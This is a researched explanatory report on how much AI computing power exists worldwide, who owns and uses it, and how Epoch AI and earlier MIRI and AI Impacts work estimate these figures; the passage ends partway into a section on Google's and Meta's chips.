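# Who holds the world's computing power, and how fast it could be moved to AI projects

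## What is being counted, and how is it estimated?

Modern AI systems require very large amounts of arithmetic. A developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a model, then runs more chips around the clock to respond to users. People in the field use "compute" to mean both this computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. Because the chips are expensive physical objects made by only a few companies, outsiders can count compute more easily than ideas or talent.

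Interest in who holds it predates the present industry. In February 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a short post, MIRI's *The world’s distribution of computation (initial findings)*. It summarised 22 pages of notes that MIRI had commissioned from the researcher Vipul Naik, and it posed three questions:

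- How quickly could a large government or corporation expand its computing capacity for a push towards AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or towards whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain?
- If a government came to see such a project as a threat to national security or to the world, how much computation could it restrict, and how quickly?
- How much extra capacity could a government, or the operator of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), obtain at once by running existing machines near full load?

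MIRI offered its answers as a "quick and dirty" starting point. They relied on data that ended in 2007, when personal computers made up two-thirds of the world's installed general-purpose computing capacity. An estimate made today has to count AI chips instead, and the right way to count them depends on the question. The speed of a build-up depends on how many chips manufacturers deliver each quarter and which buyers get them first. A government that wants to restrict compute needs to know where the chips are and who controls them. The idle reserve depends on how much of the existing capacity is already in use.

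### Operations, chips and the H100-equivalent

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that have fractional parts. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s, the number of these steps per second, measures the speed of a machine. Press reports often confuse the two. The two big jobs in AI are training, in which a developer makes a model by adjusting its internal parameters on data, and inference, in which someone runs the finished model.

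An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that dominate both jobs, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most common. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were developed from video-game hardware. Google designs its own chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), as do Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend). The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of how many of these chips have been bought worldwide, and most figures now in circulation trace back to it. Its sales dataset covers the flagship chips of six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It excludes gaming cards, although some AI practitioners use them, and the chips in self-driving cars.

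Chips differ in speed, and a chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number, so a quoted speed means little without the number format. Shorter numbers are less exact but much faster to process. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits runs about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e.

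The H100e is a convenient but crude unit because it compares chips only by peak speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because its peak speed is the same as the H100's, even though it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory to the H100's 80, which helps a good deal with large models. Chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic are counted at their 16-bit speed. Such a chip would count as only half an H100e even if it matched the H100 at 16-bit work, because the H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits. The peak speeds come from data sheets, and no real workload reaches them.

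### From a chip maker's revenue to a developer's fleet

Chip makers seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. Nvidia reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, of which $102.3 billion came from what it labels compute and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of the compute revenue came from hardware. It splits each quarter's amount among chip models, mostly using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. It estimates that a Hopper chip (the generation of the H100 and H200) cost $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, and that a GB200, from the later Blackwell generation, costs $33,000 to $42,000.

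Price is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips outside China, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure. Epoch AI lists possible reasons (prices set too high, revenue assigned to the wrong generation) but does not determine which explains the gap. An error of that size matters a lot when ranking two companies of similar size, but hardly at all when asking whether capacity doubles in nine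 months or in three years.

Epoch AI has less evidence for other designers. Google gets its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip, calculated as component costs plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one company statement about Trainium2 volumes. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates and has no revenue model of its own.

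Epoch AI next assigns the chips to owners. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. These are the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which for the period through 2024 imply about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google. It then compares the result with each company's capital expenditure, meaning its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Keeping Meta at 11% would have meant that the share of its capital expenditure going to Nvidia shrank in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon,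 Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, and all remaining chips to a category called "Other". The model contains no explicit estimate of chips smuggled into mainland China.

Ownership data reveal little about how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because both companies rent nearly all of it. Epoch AI instead estimates their compute from the electricity it uses or the bills for renting it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the full method. The calculation for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025.

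1. Decide what the gigawatts measure. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that they refer to the computing equipment alone and 10% that they include cooling and the rest of the building.
2. Work out which chips drew the power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
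3. Convert watts into chips. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.

The third step explains why gigawatts are a poor unit of compute. By those figures, a megawatt can power about 690 H100e of the older chips or 1,210 H100e of the newer ones. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year.

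The estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, based on power, is 1.74 million H100e. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year and the market rental price of chips, is 1.64 million. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods share few inputs. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending. The evidence for Anthropic is worse because the main figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

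### What the ranges cover

Each of these results is a range of estimates, which Epoch AI produces by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain input (such as a price, a market share or a delay) from a range the researchers think plausible, calculates the answer, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI makes 10,000 draws for a related dataset on chip components. The headline figure is the median, and the 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. OpenAI's headline figure is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

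Epoch AI warns that such ranges need to be compared carefully. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 8 and 16 million chips, and company A certainly holds a fifth of them and company B an eighth. A's range is then 1.6 to 3.2 million and B's is 1 to 2 million. The ranges overlap, but A holds more chips than B whatever the total is, because both companies' holdings rise and fall with the same total.

A simulation also covers only the uncertainties that its builders included. When Epoch AI rebuilt its model of Google's chips, estimated TPU compute rose by 36% but the estimated number of units rose by only 5%, because the old model assumed Google was adopting its more advanced chips more slowly than it was. Errors like this in the sales estimates carry over into the estimates of who owns the chips. The 90% ranges are therefore best read as a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

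### Sold, owned, used, located

If Nvidia delivers a GB200 to a server assembler, Oracle buys it and installs it in Texas, and OpenAI then rents it, that GB200 belongs in four tallies: Nvidia's sales, Oracle's holdings, OpenAI's fleet and the stock in the United States.

| Count | What it records | Main evidence | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | Delivery to the maker's immediate customer | Makers' revenue, chip prices | The makers' unsold inventory; the wait before the chips run |
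| Owned | The company that controls the chip | Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' shares, capital expenditure | Who rents it; chips smuggled into China |
| Used | The developer that trains and runs models on it | Power capacity, cloud spending | Most users other than the leading developers |
| Located | The country where the chip arrives | Customs and domestic production data | Owners and users in other countries |

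Figures for who owns AI compute are easy to confuse with figures for where it is located, particularly when the numbers are similar. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. The two percentages are similar by coincidence. American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad, and many chips in the United States belong to other owners.

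Ownership and use also differ within a single company. Google owns chips that Google DeepMind trains on, chips that rank advertisements and search results, and chips that it rents to Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind. It is sometimes unclear whether a chip counts as used by a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding them changes a developer's total by around 10–25%.

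Operational capacity, meaning chips that are installed, powered and in use, is smaller than any tally of sales. Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months after delivery, on top of the time a chip spends with a server assembler. Because the market more than doubles every year, a delay of a few months means that a sizeable share of all the chips sold is not yet running.

### Why the unit changes the answer

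How fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing depends on what is measured. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Li, compares all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. The stock's capacity for peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times.

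The second figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once under one standard load. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that each request in this load comes with 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text, already processed and stored, and adds about 1,000 new ones. This requires fairly little new arithmetic. The main demands are on memory, which must hold the stored text and deliver it quickly, and on the links between chips. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe the same bottleneck from their own tests: long conversations fill a chip's fast memory, and operators have to move part of the stored text to slower memory and back.

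Newer chips have improved most in these respects. A GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of an H200 on the index, but its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. So Nvidia's Blackwell chips make up about 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only 50% of its peak operations. The 90% range for the growth figure, 4.2 to 5.1 times, is well above 2.6, so errors in the sales data are unlikely to explain the gap.

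The index models hardware and makes no allowance for immature software. When Epoch AI tested it with Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate of 4.6 is unaffected if other chips fall short by the same fraction, but it is too high if new chips fall further short than old ones because programmers have had less time to tune software for them. Peak operations remain the better guide for training runs, where the load is mostly arithmetic.

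### The arithmetic of a training run

One formula converts a fleet of chips into an amount of training:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It falls well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails during a long run. Utilisation also commonly means the share of time a machine is busy at all, and a chip that is busy all the time can still run at 40% of its peak speed. MIRI's question about idle computers was about this second meaning.

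Take a million H100e, a little over half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate. Developers have done much of their training with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Assume 40% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

OpenAI never published the corresponding figure for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, but the usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical run is roughly 150 times as large as that, and about six times as large as the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and listed as the largest then known.

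The formula multiplies its factors, so a planner can halve the training time by doubling the number of chips or, where the model tolerates it, by using 8-bit arithmetic to double their peak speed. The same million H100e would take about 14 hours to match the computation used to train GPT-4 and about two weeks to match that used for Grok 4. Both figures assume that all the chips work on one job and still reach 40% utilisation, which requires very fast connections among them.

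## How much computing power does the world have?

The million H100e in that example are about a twentieth of what chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. No public register lists the rest. Researchers estimate the world's total from device counts, prices and spending, and their figures for the middle of the 2010s differ by a factor of up to several thousand. MIRI already had the highest of these estimates when it posed its three questions.

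### The inventory of 2007

Most early estimates start from an inventory by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who tracked 60 categories of information technology from 1986 to 2007. They estimated how many of each kind of computer existed and how many instructions a typical one could carry out per second, then multiplied the two. An instruction is one basic step of a program, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. They estimated that all the world's general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007.

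According to Naik's notes for MIRI, personal computers, including laptops, had 66% of this capacity, game consoles 25%, mobile phones and pocket organisers 6%, and servers and mainframes 3%. Supercomputers had 0.03%, a tenth of the share of pocket calculators. These are shares of installed capacity, which is what the machines could do if they ran at full speed all day. Hilbert and López also estimated how much computing the machines actually did. By that measure, the share of personal computers falls to 52% and that of servers rises to 11%.

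General-purpose machines held only 3% of the world's computing power in 2007, down from 40% in 1986. Hilbert and López also counted processors built for particular tasks, such as graphics chips, which raise the 2007 total to about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second. Personal computers held two-thirds of the general-purpose share, or about 2% of the total, although they are often said to have held most of the world's computing power. Naik thought the 97% in specialized processors would be of little help to a new project because nobody can really repurpose a chip built for one task. That is true of many such chips, but the category included graphics processors, from which modern AI chips are largely descended.

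### An extrapolation and its price

When Naik wrote in early 2014, the inventory was more than six years old. General-purpose capacity had been doubling every 18 months and special-purpose capacity every 14 months. Naik guessed that the world's computers were performing between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP/s and could reach 10^22 to 10^24 if they all ran at full capacity, though he added that the energy cost would be prohibitive.

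Simple extrapolation reaches only the bottom of that second range. A stock of 2 × 10^20 that grows by 83% a year for six and a half years becomes about 10^22. The higher values probably come from an ambiguity in the notes, which describe the 2007 figure in one place as capacity and in another as computation done. If it were computation done, capacity would be many times larger, since most home computers sit idle most of the time. But Hilbert and López estimated capacity, so their data don't support that extra factor.

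Katja Grace (2016), in *Mysteries of global hardware*, attacked the range from another side, by asking what so much hardware would cost. She was writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She first tripled Naik's figures to allow for two more years of growth, then applied a price of $3 for each billion FLOP/s, which was about the cheapest on the market:

3 × 10^22 FLOP/s × $3 × 10^-9 per FLOP/s ≈ $10^14

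The top of the range came to $10^16. Total world wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, the longer analysis behind her post, compares yearly costs with yearly output instead. If hardware lasts three years, a billion FLOP/s costs about $1 a year, and the computing capacity in Naik's unadjusted range would have cost 13% to 1,300% of gross world product.

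Grace considered whether very large projects might have bought their hardware far more cheaply than everyone else. But her prices already included supercomputers, and Titan, a large American machine made of graphics chips and ordinary processors, was no cheaper per operation than its parts. She also ran the check on the 2007 inventory. At that year's prices, 2 × 10^20 instructions per second would have cost about a trillion dollars, or 1.5% of world output, which is believable, so the problem began with the extrapolation.

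Grace's own estimate starts from spending. Market researchers' reports suggested that the world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on computer hardware in 2015. The range is wide because their figures are inconsistent. The data company Statista, for example, gave $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, the 2015 spending would buy 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and three years of purchases at that rate would buy 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21. Grace then divided the lower end by four, mainly because earlier years' purchases were smaller and many buyers do not choose the cheapest hardware. This put the lower end below the 2007 inventory. She thought it unlikely that the world's stock of computers had shrunk, so she raised the lower end again and settled on 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015.

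Grace's objection to Naik's estimate is much stronger than her replacement for it. Even the bottom of Naik's range could be right only if hardware had been several times cheaper than the cheapest Grace could find. Her own figure depends on market reports that differ by a factor of five and on a guess about how long computers last, and AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date. She also did not explain why, if her figure is right, growth in the world's computing power slowed to at most 25% a year after 2007, from 61% (general-purpose) or 86% (special-purpose) a year in the previous two decades.

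For whole brain emulation, the project that MIRI named alongside AGI, the amount of computation needed has always been more uncertain than the amount the world has. AI Impacts collected estimates of the computation a human brain performs, ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. At the median of 10^18 FLOP/s, all the world's hardware in 2015 would have matched between 200 and 1,500 brains.

### All the graphics chips in 2023

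AI Impacts returned to the subject in April 2023 with a narrower count, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* It multiplies consulting firms' estimates of annual world spending on GPUs by a published trend in FLOP/s per dollar, then subtracts the chips that have probably failed, assuming an average lifespan of six years. The result is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21. Google's TPUs make up less than 1% of that total. The researchers had a public figure for only one Google site, in Oklahoma, and assumed that six others held as many chips.

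This total covers gaming cards and probably the graphics circuits inside laptops and phones. Except for the TPUs, it measures ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AI Impacts added a note in 2024 saying that the total likely reflects peak speeds. Even so, it is less than half the minimum Naik gave for all computers nine years earlier. That supports Grace, though not independently, because both calculations divide spending by price.

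Few of these chips were in AI data centres. Epoch AI's sales tables show that Nvidia sold about 920,000 of its main data-centre chips, the A100, the H100 and their versions for China, between January 2022 and March 2023. Their data-sheet speeds for 32-bit arithmetic add up to roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about half a percent of AI Impacts' total. Including older data-centre chips would raise the share, but by this measure nearly all of the world's graphics hardware was still in consumers' hands in early 2023.

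### The present stock of AI chips

That was just before the rush to buy AI chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 0.4 million H100e sold from the start of 2022 to March 2023, 1.6 million by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a figure of about 20 million for the end of 2025. At 8 bits, 20 million H100e can perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^22 at 16 bits.

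Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which announced its sales dataset, gives a lower figure of more than 15 million H100e. The difference is due more to timing than to a change in Epoch's view. An edition of the dataset from late January 2026 included Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October 2025, and chipmakers were by then selling about 4 million H100e a quarter.

The total for 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Epoch AI's quarterly figures sum to 12.6 million H100e by the end of June 2025, and Li found that the cumulative stock grew 2.6 times in the following year, which implies about 33 million H100e sold by the middle of 2026. A second estimate uses Epoch AI's October 2026 report that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Makers sold 5.8 million H100e in the first half of 2025, so they should have sold about 14 million more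 in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to 34 million. The second estimate checks only the arithmetic, because the data for both come from the same models.

One more quarter at that pace would bring the total to about 44 million by the end of September 2026. The first evidence for that quarter is consistent with this pace. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, two and a half times the figure for a year earlier. But 44 million is a projection, so 33 million is the safer number to use. The 33 million may be somewhat low, because Epoch AI has raised its estimates of Google's chips since it published the quarterly figures used here.

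A New York Times article of July 2026, quoted in the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, credits Epoch AI with a count of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. This looks like the H100e total for the end of 2025, reported without its unit. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 19 million physical chips by September 2025, but their combined computing power was only 16.5 million H100e because many were older or cheaper models. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 12% of the units and 35% of the computing power.

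These totals include chips that have since failed or been retired. Epoch AI argues that the effect is small, and the sales dates support this, since less than a tenth of the capacity sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025 was sold before 2024. A shared error in prices or market shares is a bigger concern. The 90% ranges for a single type of chip mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the estimate. Independent errors partly cancel when the estimates are added together, but a wrong assumption about the price of Nvidia's chips would move most of the total in one direction.

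Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres through satellite images and building permits. Its *AI data centers* reports that the 86 sites it covers held an estimated 44% of global AI compute by September 2026. Calculating that share requires a figure for the world total, so the share cannot confirm the total. It does show that outside researchers have not yet mapped where a large part of the stock is. The biggest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists it at 1.475 million H100e in November 2026, or about 4% of all the AI compute sold by the middle of that year.

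### From sale to operation

The best public evidence on the delay between sale and operation comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. As Epoch AI notes, CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it began earning income from its hardware about three months after delivery. By late 2025, it said the delay had fallen to weeks.

Those figures probably understate the full lag. CoreWeave counts from when the hardware arrives, but Nvidia may record a sale earlier, when it hands the chips to a company that builds them into servers. CoreWeave is also a specialist whose business depends on fast installation, and it gave these figures to investors.

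Epoch AI estimates the world's operational stock at the end of 2025 under two assumptions. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the stock equals everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it equals everything sold by the end of June, about 12 million. On these assumptions, between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running.

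That share follows from the growth rate and the delay. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and installation takes *t* years, then

share not yet running = 1 − g^(−t)

If the stock triples in a year, close to the 2025 rate, a three-month delay in putting chips into service leaves 24% of the stock waiting, and a six-month delay leaves 42%. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, the same delays would leave 4% and 9%. At the 2.6-fold growth rate of the year to June 2026, the operational stock in mid-2026 was about 26 million H100e with a three-month delay and 20 million with a six-month delay. The 20 million estimate also matches the New York Times figure, if the newspaper meant H100e in service. Installing chips faster gives an operator a one-time gain in capacity without buying more chips.

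### AI chips beside other machines

AI chips are one part of the world's computing hardware. The table sets them beside other machines, in orders of magnitude.

| Machines | Operations per second | Date | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold (about 33 million H100e) | 3 × 10^22 | Mid-2026 | 16-bit, peak |
| All graphics chips, mostly consumer | 4 × 10^21 | Early 2023 | 32-bit, peak |
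| 500 fastest listed supercomputers | 3 × 10^18 | November 2021 | 64-bit, measured |
| Personal computers | 4 × 10^18 | 2007 | Instructions |
| Game consoles | 2 × 10^18 | 2007 | Instructions |
| Mobile phones | 4 × 10^17 | 2007 | Instructions |
| Ordinary servers and mainframes | 2 × 10^17 | 2007 | Instructions |

The last four rows are Hilbert and López's shares of their general-purpose total, and they are badly out of date. They also count instructions, which do not convert neatly into FLOP because a single instruction on a modern processor can trigger many arithmetic steps or none. The supercomputer figure comes from a reader's comment on AI Impacts' page. The comment adds up the Top500, a public ranking of the fastest machines that their owners choose to enter.

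Round numbers give a rough idea of how much the quantities in the old rows have changed. The same reader puts a 2017 Xbox at 6 trillion operations per second. A hundred million consoles of that speed would reach 6 × 10^20 operations per second. Four billion phones with a tenth of the speed would reach 2.4 × 10^21, and 50 million servers with half of it would reach 1.5 × 10^20. The device counts and the speeds of the phones and servers are assumptions. Adding these figures to the table would also count some computing power twice, because the phones and consoles overlap with the row for graphics chips.

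AI chips have far more computing power than public supercomputers, even allowing for differences in how the two are measured. Supercomputers run their benchmark on 64-bit numbers, and an H100 is about a fifteenth as fast at 64 bits as at 16. Many other AI chips do relatively worse. But the table shows a ten-thousandfold gap, so AI chips would still be far ahead if their figure were divided by fifteen, or even by a hundred. The supercomputer list has grown since 2021, but not by enough to close the gap.

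Consumer devices quite possibly still have more raw 32-bit computing power than all the AI data centres together. Epoch AI's rough rule is that specialised 16-bit arithmetic is ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which would give the AI chips sold by mid-2026 about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits. AI Impacts had already counted 4 × 10^21 for all graphics chips three years earlier, and people have kept buying gaming cards and phones since. The comparison at 16 bits is uncertain too, because recent gaming cards have their own specialised 16-bit circuits and no published inventory counts them. AI chips matter as much for their fast memory and the links between them, which scattered home devices lack, as for their share of the world's computing power.

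## Which companies own AI chips, and which developers use them?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier edition of the estimate put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact share could therefore be off by several percentage points, but it rose in both editions.

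The table shows chips sold by the end of 2025, including those still waiting for installation.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million (90% range 4.3–5.9) | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 million | 34% |
| Meta | 2.3 million (1.9–2.8) | 12% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies together | about 1 million | just over 5% |
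| Other | about 4 million | about 20% |

The Google and Meta figures come from Epoch AI's newest models, and the Chinese share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The xAI figure covers chips in working data centres. The joint figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the hyperscalers' 71% minus Google's and Meta's shares, and "Other" is what remains of the world total of 20 million.

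Google leads because it designs its own chips. Its TPUs account for about 3.7 million of its 5 million H100e, and without them it would own less than Meta. Microsoft is probably the largest of the three companies in the joint row. If its 21% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 also held for the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, it would own about 2.7 million. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 0.9 million H100e, and it also owns many Nvidia chips. Meta and Microsoft also make their own AI chips, but Epoch AI leaves these out because the volumes are small.

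Spending in 2026 gives no sign that the hyperscalers' share of AI computing power has fallen. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the five companies' capital expenditure at $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the money would buy roughly 2.8 times as much computing power as a year earlier, while total sales of AI compute have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The comparison is loose because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment.

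### The owners outside the big five

The "Other" row is probably at least as large as either Microsoft's or Amazon's holdings. Epoch AI thinks the most important companies in this row are the neoclouds, young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, with 850 megawatts of active capacity. At the efficiencies of Nvidia's last two chip generations, that would support 600,000 to 1 million H100e, which is probably more than xAI owned. Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and dozens of other neoclouds are smaller.

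The row also includes businesses that buy chips to keep control of their data, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to sovereign AI, its term for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Companies seem to own most of these projects, so many of the chips are already counted in the neocloud group.

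The company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. One customer, which Epoch AI says is almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds to its own customers. The hyperscalers therefore had access to more than the 71% they owned, although they also rented a large part of their own chips to others.

Epoch AI counts the company that controls a chip as its owner, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender holds the chips as collateral. This definition suits a study of who can direct computing power, but the figures would be a misleading guide to company assets.

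### Compute by developer

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts the compute available to five American developers for research, training and inference. Some of that compute may be idle at times.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
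| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division of Meta that develops its most advanced models. The table includes no Chinese developers, but all Chinese companies together owned only about as much compute as Meta Superintelligence Labs used.

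Either OpenAI or DeepMind may have had the most compute, since DeepMind's range extends beyond OpenAI's at both ends. The order of DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's division is also uncertain. OpenAI was almost certainly ahead of Anthropic, even though their ranges overlap, because OpenAI reportedly spent more than twice as much on compute in 2025 and had raised about 50% more money. Meta's division probably did not have the most compute either, because it would have needed nearly every working chip Meta owned to match OpenAI's median. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, since its range is entirely below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and overlaps Meta's only slightly. A separate run of the model in Epoch AI's documentation puts SpaceXAI at 635,000 H100e, which is not different enough to change its rank.

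OpenAI's figure is the easiest to reproduce. Epoch AI's model adjusts the disclosed 1.9 gigawatts to a median of 1,950 megawatts, to allow for rounding and reporting error, and assumes that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. With Epoch AI's speeds and power draws for the two generations, the conversion is:

(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) W ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

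1,950 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

The full simulation gives 1.74 million, probably because it also includes older A100 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt. If the 1.9 gigawatts also covered cooling and the rest of the building, which Epoch AI considers unlikely, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million.

The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. According to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic might have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper.

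Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which came out after Epoch AI's estimate, supports the first explanation. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, $7.3 billion in the whole year and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its spending therefore more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, to about $5 billion.

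These figures also allow a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips. The half-years on either side of December 2025 correspond to annual spending rates of $10 billion and $18 billion, which puts the rate at the turn of the year near $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates that large buyers on long contracts then paid about $1.34 per H100e-hour, or $11,700 a year for each H100e. At that price Anthropic could have rented 1.1 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's 1.19 million. Anthropic may have paid a lower price, which would make the true number higher, but some of the money went to things other than chips, which would make it lower.

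### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

Google and Meta own their chips, so their total holdings are easier to estimate than OpenAI's. But neither publishes what share of its chips goes to its AI division, and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's division depend on that share.

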